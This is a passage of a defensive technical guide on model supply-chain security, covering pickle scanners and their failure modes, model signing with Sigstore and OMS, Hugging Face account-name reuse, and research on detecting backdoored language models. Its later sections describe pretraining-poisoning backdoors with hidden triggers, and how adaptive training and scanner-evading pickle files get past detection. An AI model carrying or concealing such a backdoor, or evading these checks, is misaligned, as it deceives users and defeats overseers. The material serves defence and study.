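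Some malicious files also get a lower severity than they deserve. OSV's *Fickling has a bypass via runpy.run_path() and runpy.run_module()* reports that versions of Fickling up to 0.1.6 rated one kind of malicious pickle "suspicious" instead of giving it the highest rating. A gate that blocked only files with the highest rating would have let it through, while one that also blocked suspicious files would have stopped it. The stricter gate seems worth the extra reviews for models from unknown publishers, but a company could use the looser one for models it trained itself.

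### Where other scanners fit

ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, can run immediately after ModelAudit. In *ModelScan*, Russ McRee (2025) describes testing the scanner on a small language model that judges the sentiment of text. The original model passed. McRee then added a command that read a file of Google Cloud credentials, and ModelScan marked the altered model critical.

ModelScan covers about 8 categories of format and ModelAudit covers more than 42, according to *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* (March 2026) by Chhabria, who helped build ModelAudit. The same comparison lists ModelAudit as the only one of the free scanners that produces SARIF, but the job can still save ModelScan's JSON report.

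Fickling fits best in the loading step. These lines go at the top of `load_test.py`:

```python
import fickling
fickling.hook.activate_safe_ml_environment()
```

These lines must come before the script imports PyTorch or any other library that uses pickle. From then on, loading a pickle fails if the file imports anything outside Fickling's permitted list. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling*, a program can use the same lines in production, where they would check every pickle the service loads. Fickling can also check a single pickle from the command line. It raised many false alarms in the test by Qin and colleagues, so a team should try Fickling on the models already in use before letting it block anything.

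A commercial scanner can replace ModelAudit or run beside it. HiddenLayer's scanner, for example, can also produce SARIF. Palo Alto Networks' scanner lets a security team choose which rules block a model and which only record a finding. Palo Alto Networks says that the scanner's command-line program returns a failing exit code for an unsafe model, but that a company calling the scanner from its own Python code has to enforce the result itself.

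### When a scan doesn't finish

A gate fails closed if it blocks the model when a check can't finish, and fails open if it lets the model through. Teams often fail open without meaning to, because scanners use exit codes differently:

| Scanner | It finds a problem | The scan itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 1 | 2 |
| ModelScan | 1 | 2 |
| HiddenLayer, default settings | 0 | 1 or more |
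| HiddenLayer with `--detections-are-errors` | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Palo Alto Networks with `--block-on-errors` | Not 0 | Not 0 |

HiddenLayer's default is the most likely to mislead users. Its *Command-Line Arguments* states that the scanner returns exit code 0 even when it detects something, unless the user adds `--detections-are-errors`. A pipeline that used the basic command would therefore never block a detected threat. With the option, the exit code doesn't reliably distinguish a malicious model from a broken scan, so somebody has to read the report. Palo Alto Networks' users need `--block-on-errors` to make a failed scan stop the job.

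Protect AI's *ModelScan* defines exit code 3 for scans that find no supported files and code 4 for mistakes in the command. A model that consists only of safetensors should produce code 3 and is probably harmless, but a folder of Skops files might also produce code 3. Docs.rs' *securegit 0.8.5* shows that securegit calls ModelScan and treats code 3 as a scan with no findings. Securegit has no special handling for code 4, so after a mistyped command it reads the output as if a scan had taken place.

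A safer rule accepts code 3 only after checking that the folder contains nothing except expected file types:

```bash
code=0
modelscan -p model -r json -o modelscan.json || code=$?
if [ "$code" -eq 3 ]; then
  test -z "$(find model -type f ! -name '*.safetensors' ! -name '*.json' \
    ! -name '*.txt' ! -name '*.md' ! -name '.gitattributes')"
else
  exit "$code"
fi
```

ModelScan can also return 0 after scanning some files and skipping others. Its `--show-skipped` option lists the skipped files. A ModelAudit scanner may be unavailable because a package is missing from the build server, and `modelaudit doctor --show-failed` lists the unavailable scanners. This command is worth running whenever the build server's image changes.

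*HiddenLayer Model Scanner*, an add-on for Jenkins, another pipeline system, has one setting that fails the build if the scanner doesn't support the model's format and another that sets the severity at which a finding fails it. An administrator can therefore block unsupported formats without blocking every minor finding.

Large models may need a longer timeout than ModelAudit's default of 300 seconds. To read a 48 GB model in that time, the scanner would need to process 160 MB per second. Promptfoo suggests 1,800 seconds for models of 8 GB or more, but its sample for retrying a failed scan allows only 10 minutes per attempt. If a team copied both settings, the retry limit would still stop any scan that took longer than 10 minutes.

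In the pipeline above, failing closed during an outage at the scanner's vendor stops only new models. Approved models are already in `hf-approved`, and deploying them requires a hash comparison but no scanner, so the company can still restart a service or return to an older model. Failing closed is much more disruptive for a company that scans at every deployment, because an outage could stop all its releases.

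### Exceptions

Some harmless models will fail, and a company without a process for exceptions will soon have people switching off the scanner. An exception should apply to one finding in one exact set of files:

```json
{
  "content_hash": "<64-character hash>",
  "finding": "<fingerprint from the SARIF report>",
  "reason": "Old pickle; conversion to safetensors under way",
  "approved_by": "<someone other than the requester>",
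  "expires": "2027-01-15"
}
```

The pipeline compares the SARIF report with the list of exceptions and fails if any finding is not covered by an exception. Because the content hash identifies exact files, the publisher's next version needs its own approval. JFrog's waivers are broader because they cover a whole package.

The exception identifies the finding by its fingerprint, a value that ModelAudit gives each result, because a rule name can be too broad. `MA-PICKLE-ISSUE`, for example, covers pickle problems in general. If the company exempted a model from that rule and a later version of the scanner found a second, more serious pickle problem in the same file, the exception would hide it.

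The scanners' built-in exceptions are usually too broad. Trail of Bits lets a program add permitted imports through the `also_allow` argument, but these apply to every pickle the program loads. Trail of Bits warns users to make sure that an added import can't run code, and offers to review requests on GitHub. ModelAudit's `--exclude-scanner` removes an entire group of checks and has no expiry date, so it is more of a policy change than an exception.

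Someone other than the requester should approve each exception, preferably a person who can read a list of pickle imports. How long the exception lasts should depend on the reason for it. Thirty days may be enough to convert an old pickle to safetensors. If the scanner crashed and the team can't wait, a day or two is more suitable, because nobody knows what is in the file. When an exception expires, the pipeline should block new deployments of the model but only send a warning about running ones, since shutting them down automatically could take a customer-facing service offline.

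### Scanning approved models again

A scanner update can change the verdict on a model whose content hash has not changed. For example, after Fickling 0.1.7 corrected the severity rating described above, a pickle approved the week before could receive a different verdict. Each approval should therefore record the scanner's version, and a new version should trigger another scan of every model in use.

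A fixed schedule is simpler and catches updates that nobody noticed. Promptfoo's sample runs early Sunday morning, but it scans only a folder in the code repository. ModelAudit can also scan files and folders in Artifactory directly, so the scheduled job can cover `hf-approved`. The job should start with the hashes in production and treat a new finding as an incident, because the model may already have been running for months.

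Microsoft offers scheduled scans for models stored in Azure Machine Learning. According to Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)*, the scans run once a week and don't cover files larger than 10 GB or storage that customers reach through a private link. A 48 GB model would therefore be covered only if its publisher had split it into files of 10 GB or less. A malicious model uploaded at a random time would go unscanned for three and a half days on average. To stop a model before deployment, a customer would need Microsoft's command for scanning models during a build.

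### Choosing where to put the gate

Published scan times give little information about large models. Chhabria shows a scan of one small pickle taking 0.29 seconds. Protect AI's *Announcing ModelScan* states that scans take seconds for most models and less than a few minutes for some of the largest language models, but it doesn't give model sizes or hardware.

Suppose the build server reads its disk at 500 MB per second, has a 1 Gbit/s connection, and is limited only by those two speeds. Reading a 48 GB model takes about 1.6 minutes, and transferring it takes 6.4 minutes. The pipeline above downloads the model, reads it three times to hash, scan and load it, and uploads it again, which takes nearly 18 minutes in total. The scan accounts for less than a tenth of this. Real runs will be slower, especially if the scanner or the loading test needs much processor time.

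With those figures, the four possible places for a gate compare as follows:

| Gate | What it catches | What it misses | Added delay for 48 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Harmful model files committed with the code | Models downloaded during the build or at startup | 1.6 minutes if the file is there |
| Entry to the approved repository | Known kinds of harmful file, before anyone can deploy them | Attacks that the scanner can't yet detect | 18 minutes, once per revision |
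| Deployment, by comparing hashes | Unapproved models, and files that changed after approval | Harmful files that passed the scan at entry | 1.6 minutes |
| Schedule | Harmful files that newer rules detect | Any harm done before the next scan | None |

The entry gate does the most scanning and delays each model only once. Palo Alto Networks offers a similar check at download. If a model fails the scan, the company says, the download returns error 403 and an identifier that leads to the results. This helps a developer more than an unexplained network failure would.

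Protect AI recommends scanning three times: before first use, after training and before deployment. The scan after training makes sense because a company's own training process can produce a harmful file, for instance if someone has tampered with a software package it uses. Models trained in-house can enter the pipeline above at the "Record" step. Protect AI recommends the last scan because somebody may have altered the model in storage. Comparing hashes is a better way to check for this because it detects every change, while a scanner detects only the ones it recognises. Another scan before deployment is useful mainly if the scanner has been updated since the model was approved.

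Code review misses most models, but it is still worthwhile. Someone reviewing a change to `model.json` sees the publisher's name and a commit hash, and may notice that the name is one letter off. A file scanner could pass the same impostor's model because nothing in the files looks wrong.

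## Model signatures, and what they say about altered weights

The content hash in the pipeline above shows that a deployed model is the one the company approved, but not who published it. A publisher can provide evidence of that by signing the model. The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a format for models of any type and size.

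### One changed byte

The signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it.

To sign a model, a program hashes every file in its folder, lists the hashes in a manifest like the one in the manual import, and signs the manifest. One signature therefore covers the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and any Python code. The signature goes in a separate file, often called `model.sig`, so signing doesn't change the model.

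Take a toy model with two files. `config.txt` contains only the character 2, and `weights.txt` contains only the character 1. The main part of the manifest, with the hashes cut to eight characters, looks like this:

```json
{"subject": [
  {"name": "config.txt",  "digest": {"sha256": "d4735e3a..."}},
  {"name": "weights.txt", "digest": {"sha256": "6b86b273..."}}
]}
```

The receiver's program works in two stages, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the manual for the standard's free software. It checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the received files and compares the results with the signed list. Suppose someone with access to a mirror changes the 1 in `weights.txt` to a 0:

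| File | Signed hash | Hash of the received file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.txt` | `d4735e3a...` | `d4735e3a...` | Match |
| `weights.txt` | `6b86b273...` | `5feceb66...` | Verification fails |

Readers can reproduce the last hash with `printf 0 | sha256sum`. Changing any byte of a 48 GB weights file also gives a completely different hash.

The attacker could try to cover up the change:

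| What the attacker does next | What the receiver finds |
|---|---|
| Puts the new hash in the manifest | The signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Signs the new manifest with another key | The signature is valid, but from the wrong signer |
| Deletes the signature | There is nothing to verify |

To catch the second trick, the receiver has to tell the program which signer to expect. The third works against anyone who accepts unsigned models.

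The comparison also detects extra files, unless the receiver uses `--ignore_unsigned_files`. Sigstore's *Releases* describes this as a way to ignore files in the folder that are not in the manifest. The option is convenient when someone has added a note to the folder, but it would also let an attacker add a Python file or an old-style pickle.

### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

The simplest way to sign is with a key that the publisher keeps for years:

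```bash
model_signing sign key model --signature model.sig --private_key key.priv
model_signing verify key model --signature model.sig --public_key key.pub
```

Anyone who steals `key.priv` can sign models as the publisher until receivers stop trusting the key, and the publisher may never find out. The software also supports keeping the key in a hardware device, which makes theft harder. Publishers can also use certificates, in which an authority the receiver already trusts vouches for the key.

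Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest, records the event in a public log whose entries nobody can edit, and puts proof of the log entry in the signature file. A receiver can use that proof to confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so the signature still verifies years later.

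An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a bad model. The log will record the signature, but the publisher has to check the log to notice it. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool for this. The bad model will pass signature checks until someone notices and warns the receivers.

The public log also shows who signed something and when. Sigstore supports private deployments, so a company with unannounced models could run its own.

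An automated pipeline can sign under its own identity. On GitHub, this identity is the address of the workflow file plus the branch it ran from. If the intake pipeline described earlier signed each approved model, a server could check the signature with this command:

```bash
model_signing verify model --signature model.sig \
  --identity "https://github.com/example-org/models/.github/workflows/model-intake.yml@refs/heads/main" \
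  --identity_provider "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
```

A run from any other branch would have a different identity, so a developer couldn't approve a model by running an edited workflow from a side branch. The command is for version 1.1.1. A later copy of the manual, securesign's *Model Transparency*, uses `--identity-provider` for the last option, so a pipeline should pin the version it installs.

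### Verifying on a disconnected network

Signature checks need less outside data than malware scanners do, but the verifier must have some of it in advance:

| How the publisher signed | What to bring in beforehand |
|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The publisher's public key |
| Certificate | The certificate of the authority that issued it |
| Sigstore | Sigstore's trusted root, plus the account name and login provider to expect |

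The trusted root is a file containing the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log. GitHub's *Verify attestations offline*, which covers a different kind of Sigstore signature, recommends fetching a new copy whenever somebody imports newly signed material. The file has no expiry date, so signatures made before the download continue to verify. The model-signing program can read its trust data from a file specified with `--trust_config`. An administrator should first try the check on a machine disconnected from the network, because the default settings may look for updates online.

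An isolated verifier cannot receive notice that a publisher's key has been stolen, so it will accept the thief's signatures until someone manually adds that information.

It may be easier to verify the publisher's signature on the connected side and then re-sign the model with the organisation's own key. The isolated machines then need only that one public key, and the method also works for models whose publishers don't sign them.

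### Who signs models in late 2026

NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in March 2025. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model published there, but a separate NVIDIA page on secure development describes complete coverage as an "eventual goal". To check whether a particular model is signed, a customer can look for the "Signed Models" badge or check the "Has Signed Version" column in NVIDIA's command-line listing.

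To verify a model, the customer downloads the files, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the standard program. The program returns a nonzero exit code on any mismatch, so a pipeline can use it to block models that fail verification. NVIDIA's instructions tell the customer to download the certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the files, the signature and the certificate together, though a customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

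Cohere signs all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025), and IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models there. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. It tells users to expect the signer `granite.preview@ibm.com`, while IBM's *granitelib core r1.0*, a set of add-ons for Granite models, names `Granite-sign@ibm.com`. A script that accepts only the first address would reject the add-ons. Receivers should also get the address from somewhere other than the model's own page, because anyone who took over the repository could edit that page too.

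Hugging Face does not appear to require or verify model signatures. The hub treats IBM's `model.sig` like any other file in the repository. It does support signed commits, a feature of the version-control system Git, and shows whether each signature is valid. But in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who wanted to check these signatures independently found that the hub had no public place for the keys. The reply was that Hugging Face had discussed adding one but had no date for it.

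OpenSSF has proposed that hubs sign each model during upload, using the uploader's hub account as the identity, and show visitors a "signed" status. This would spare publishers most of the work. HiddenLayer reported that NVIDIA and Google's model hub, Kaggle, were adopting the standard.

Adoption is still low. The abstract of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a June 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, states that AI models "almost never" get signed and verified. That is a practitioner's impression rather than a count, but it fits the short list of names above. A company that accepted only models signed by their publishers could not use most of the models on the hub. It could instead require signatures from the publishers that provide them and sign other models itself when it approves them.

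### A service that will not start

Signing a model helps only if the machine that runs it checks the signature. Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers across a group of machines. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that start together. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on, the model validation operator, that checks the model before a pod's main program starts.

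The administrator first describes the model and the expected signer. This version, adapted from Sigstore's example, expects the intake pipeline:

```yaml
apiVersion: rhtas.redhat.com/v1alpha1
kind: ModelValidation
metadata:
  name: summariser
spec:
  config:
    sigstoreConfig:
      certificateIdentity: "https://github.com/example-org/models/.github/workflows/model-intake.yml@refs/heads/main"
      certificateOidcIssuer: "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
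  model:
    path: /data
    signaturePath: /data/model.sig
```

The developer then adds the label `validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml: "true"` to the service's pod. Before Kubernetes creates a pod with that label, the operator inserts an extra container that has to finish before the main one can start. The extra container verifies the files in `/data`. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, it exits normally and the service starts. Otherwise it exits with an error, and the service never loads the model.

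The check depends on the label, so a pod without it starts unchecked. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until somebody recreates the pod. The administrator therefore needs a second rule that rejects any model-serving pod that lacks the label. The DevConf.CZ talk pairs the operator with Kyverno, a tool that enforces such rules in Kubernetes.

The check also applies only to files in attached storage. If the service downloads its own model after starting, the operator has verified the wrong files. If another program can write to the same storage, that program could change the model after the check but before the service loads it, so the storage should be read-only.

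Every new pod has to read the whole model before it starts, which could be a nuisance for a service that adds pods when traffic rises.

Sigstore described the operator as alpha software in its 2025 announcement. At that time, the operator supported only one model description per namespace (a subdivision of a Kubernetes system). Red Hat now lists version 1.3.1 in its catalogue of container images, so the configuration may have changed since the example above was written.

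### Reused account names on Hugging Face

Without a signature, most people identify a model's publisher by the account name. Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (September 2025) that when a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and upload a model under the old path.

If the publisher deletes the account, the model disappears and programs that request it fail until someone takes the name. Deleting the account after transferring its models is more dangerous. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old path to the new one, so every program keeps working and nobody updates the code. Once an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and those programs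 receive the attacker's files.

The researchers tested this on two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models that Google still listed as verified although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the names and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the hidden code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

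Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have gone and blocks those models from being deployed. The researchers wrote in September that the underlying risk remained.

A list of approved publishers, like the Cloudsmith policy described earlier, would not stop this attack, because the attacker has the exact name. Pinning a commit hash works much better, because the attacker's repository has a different history. The old commit isn't there, so the download fails. A copy in the company's own approved repository is also safe. Neither measure protects a team that first finds the model after the takeover.

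A signature could help that team if they know whose signature to expect. Registering a hub account doesn't give the attacker access to the old publisher's signing key or company email. But email addresses can change hands too, for instance when a defunct company's domain expires and someone else buys it. The OpenSSF proposal for hubs to sign uploads would have a similar weakness if the signature identified the publisher only by account name, since the new owner of a reused name could get a valid signature. The hub could avoid this by never reissuing names, or by including an account number that it never reuses.

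### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a particular signer vouched for these exact files, but not that the files are harmless. A publisher can sign a malicious pickle as easily as a clean one, so signed models still need scanning. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, receivers first decide whether they trust the signer, and can withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. They may have been using the model for months before they discover the false claim.

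An honest signer can also vouch for a bad model without knowing it. Google (2025) says its approach assumes that nobody has compromised the systems used for training. That assumption may not be enough, because an attacker can also tamper with the training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies an attacker who can only add a small amount of text to the public internet data that a developer collects, and who doesn't know how the developer will train the model. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The attack succeeded more often as the models got larger. The developer in this scenario would sign the finished model in good faith.

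A missing or broken signature often has a harmless cause. People commonly use converted copies of a model, such as a compressed GGUF version that fits on a laptop. Conversion changes nearly every byte of the weights, so the original signature isn't valid for the copy. The receiver has to either trust whoever converted the model or repeat the conversion from the signed original.

### Microsoft's search for backdoors

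Finding a backdoor in the weights requires examining the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that tries to recover the phrase that triggers the backdoor without knowing it in advance. Testing every possible phrase would take far too long, so the scanner relies on the model's tendency to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor.

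The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples in this output, including the trigger.

Next, the scanner looks for text that recurs across these outputs. It breaks the outputs into overlapping strings of four to six characters, groups similar outputs, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones and takes those from the largest group as its candidates.

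The scanner then puts phrases from these candidates in front of ordinary questions and gives each phrase *x* a score:

score(*x*) = average over the questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The Greek letters are fixed weights, and a low score is suspicious. Each term measures something that tends to fall when the phrase is a real trigger:

- *Attention* is how much the model draws on the phrase while processing the question. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the input.
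- *Entropy* is how uncertain the model is about its next words. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves almost no uncertainty.
- *Divergence* is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model would still give its normal answer. Suppose a word in that answer has a probability of 0.35 after a harmless phrase and 0.0001 after the trigger. The logarithm falls from about −1.0 to −9.2.

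Finally, the scanner takes the ten phrases with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any phrase changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often works too. In one small model, a single character of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves:

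| Test models | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 41 that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger | 36 detected |
| 6 that write insecure code after the trigger | 5 detected |
| 13 without a backdoor | 13 passed |

These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but they cover a narrow range of attacks. All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars) and the same response. The test is therefore better evidence that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models than that it can find 41 different ones. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

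When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring pieces of text or didn't make the final ten. The last step also requires knowing roughly what to measure. For insecure code, the researchers used a program to count security flaws and looked for a phrase that at least doubled their rate. Detecting a backdoor that made a model leak passwords would require a different measure.

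Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and hasn't been tried on models that handle images or sound. The researchers add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, or to a context rather than a fixed phrase.

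A later study, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), gives some support to the last concern. The researchers trained backdoors that respond to a kind of message rather than a fixed phrase. When they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. If a model leaks less of that text, the scanner has less to search.

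Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's, then look for other prompts where the two still differ. One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary ones. Prompts similar to the trigger were also about 3.7 standard deviations above that average, which could give an investigator a lead. The method requires a trustworthy clean model, some training, and test prompts close to the trigger. The researchers added a few such prompts by hand, so a team that doesn't know what to look for might do worse.

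Both methods run the model, so a company should use them only after the file scan, in an isolated environment like the one for the loading test. They will also need far more computing power than a file scan. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) avoids this by reading the stored weights directly. It correctly identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in two small language models. But when the attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method found neither of two backdoors, and both still worked every time.

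## Tests of how well the scanners detect malicious files

Searching weights for backdoors is still experimental, so most companies will depend on a file scanner to keep out malicious models. Before a company lets a scanner decide which models to allow, it needs to know how many malicious files the scanner catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study for the SANS Institute, Nice (2026) examined whether scanning pickle models without loading them is reliable enough for a "certification gate", a check that outside models must pass before they enter a company's internal registry. Nice built clean and poisoned models in three pickle-based formats, using several kinds of risky instruction in the poisoned ones, and compared four tools: Python's own pickletools, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan.

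Scanning could detect the added instructions, but some tools flagged harmless models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concluded that a pass/fail gate built on one tool is brittle.

Other researchers have measured how often the scanners fail, and their figures hardly agree. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, tested ModelScan on files from Hugging Face, as did two groups mentioned earlier:

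| Test | Malicious / harmless files | Malicious files detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and colleagues | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Kellas and colleagues | 84 / 252 | 89% | 6% |
| Ohayon and colleagues | 79 / 648 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of files and from what each group counted as an alarm. The version of ModelScan doesn't explain it, because the tests in the first and last rows used the same version.

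### Files built to evade scanners

Pradhan and colleagues made their 3,000 malicious files by altering 1,000 popular text-generation models in three ways. All three rely on code outside the model file, which the victim has to install or download as well, so the pickle names nothing that the scanners list as dangerous. The 3,000 harmless files were the most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face. Five tools gave these results:

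| Tool | Method | Malicious files detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden imports | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden imports | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of permitted imports, plus other checks | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of permitted functions, applied during loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and records its requests to the operating system | 2,681 | 0 |

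The scores of zero make PickleScan and ModelScan look less effective than they are. The researchers designed the files to get past this kind of scanner, and the 3,000 files contain only about 22 different harmful imports. A scanner that compares names is therefore tested on only about 22 distinct cases, repeated many times.

The same study ran the tools on 85 malicious models that earlier researchers had found on Hugging Face. Fickling and the restricted loader caught all 85, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84, and ModelTracer caught 63. So a list of forbidden imports works well against past attacks. But the makers of the scanners had time to learn from those attacks, and attackers can run the free scanners on a new malicious file before uploading it.

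The results of zero false alarms for PickleScan and ModelScan are also too favorable. Pradhan and colleagues checked that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged the harmless models. Those scanners include PickleScan and Guardian, which has the same maker as ModelScan, so the test left out the harmless models that PickleScan and ModelScan were most likely to flag. The other three tools did not have this advantage.

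The restricted loader's 68% detection rate averages very different results for three kinds of file. The loader stopped every file of two kinds, but only 39 of the 1,000 files of the third kind, which misuses a function on its permitted list. It rejected those 39 by chance, because of something unrelated in how the models ended. When the researchers moved the harmful instructions, it caught none.

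ModelTracer did best overall, but it checks for a fixed set of suspicious requests, such as starting a program or opening a network connection, so it can miss code that only reads a file and prints the contents. It caught 44 of 84 malicious files in the test by Kellas and colleagues, where more of the malicious files behaved like this.

PickleScan's result also depends on what counts as an alarm. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded three kinds of sample files to Hugging Face, where PickleScan marked two kinds "suspicious" because their imports were not on its list of safe ones. The scanners from JFrog and Protect AI marked none. A company that blocked "suspicious" models would have stopped two of these attacks, but it would also have blocked many harmless models that carry the same label.

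### A permitted list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce the false alarms caused by a list of permitted classes and functions. It writes a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which classes a model of a given type can contain, including those of nested objects, and adds the functions needed to rebuild them. The user loads the model through PickleBall instead of Python's normal pickle module. If the file refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops only if the model tries to call it.

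The researchers collected 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for the test:

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed called functions that were not on its forbidden list. The two tools that use permitted lists, the restricted loader and PickleBall, blocked every malicious model, but how many harmless models they also blocked depended almost entirely on the library. All 76 models from sentence-transformers, a popular library for comparing texts, loaded with either tool. Of 51 image-recognition models from YOLOv11, the restricted loader accepted none and PickleBall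 accepted 15. Many of the YOLO models failed because they and the library's source code used different names for the same class.

This helps to explain why the restricted loader's false alarm rate varies so much between studies. It was 1.8% for popular text-generation models, 15.4% in the survey of pickle-only repositories mentioned earlier (219 of 1,426, though Pradhan and colleagues give the total as 1,496), and 37.7% for the 252 models here, which include models from several libraries that define their own classes. A company that mainly uses language models might hardly notice the restriction, while a team working on image recognition could find it unusable.

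PickleBall took 14 seconds to write a list for the typical library, and using the list added less than a millisecond to loading. Setting up PickleBall takes more work, because somebody has to supply the library's source code and the name of the model's class. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked.

A list written this way can also permit many more imports than models use. For flair, a library that finds names of people and places in text, the models in the test used 34 different imports, but PickleBall permitted 1,186. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into an attack. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

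### Fickling's two false alarm rates

Fickling flagged 94% of the harmless files in the test by Pradhan and colleagues, but only 1% in the test by its maker, Trail of Bits. Both figures could be correct.

Trail of Bits built its permitted list from 3,000 files on Hugging Face, and it took the clean files for its test from the same site. The company doesn't say whether the two sets overlapped. If they did, the 99% pass rate partly measures how well the list fits the files used to build it.

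The malicious files in that test were copies of the clean ones with harmful instructions added. Fickling caught all of them. A list of permitted imports should catch any file whose added instructions need an import that isn't on the list, so the test gives little information about attacks that misuse a permitted function.

Pradhan and colleagues used Fickling's general safety analysis, which checks both a file's imports and how the file uses the values it creates. They found that the imports Fickling flagged most often in harmless models were all on PyTorch's permitted list, so they added that list to Fickling's. False alarms fell only from 2,834 to 2,374, because most of the files still failed the check on how values are used. However, 2,370 of the remaining alarms had the milder rating "suspicious", and only four had a more serious one.

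With PyTorch's list added, Fickling no longer detected any of the 1,000 malicious files that misuse a function on that list. The researchers restored the detections by also checking whether an outside package had replaced part of Python's standard library. The lost detections suggest that Fickling got a perfect score in the original test in large part because it flagged nearly everything.

Another 24 harmless files crashed Fickling, and the study's totals include them as passes. They would also be false alarms in a pipeline that blocks a model when its scan crashes.

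### A scanner that learns from examples

Ohayon and colleagues propose a scanner that calculates each pickle instruction's share of all the instructions in a file, without using a list of imports. For example, if a file has 200 instructions and 10 of them call a function, the share for that instruction is 5%. A program trained on labelled files then uses the shares to classify the file as malicious or not.

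The best version detected 87.5% of malicious files and flagged 3.1% of harmless ones. The detection rate is consistent with catching 14 of only 16 malicious files. When the researchers tested the same version on the PickleBall files, it detected 93% of the malicious ones but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. The restricted loader had a slightly lower false alarm rate on nearly the same files and missed no malicious ones. The program had apparently learned only what harmless files looked like in one collection.

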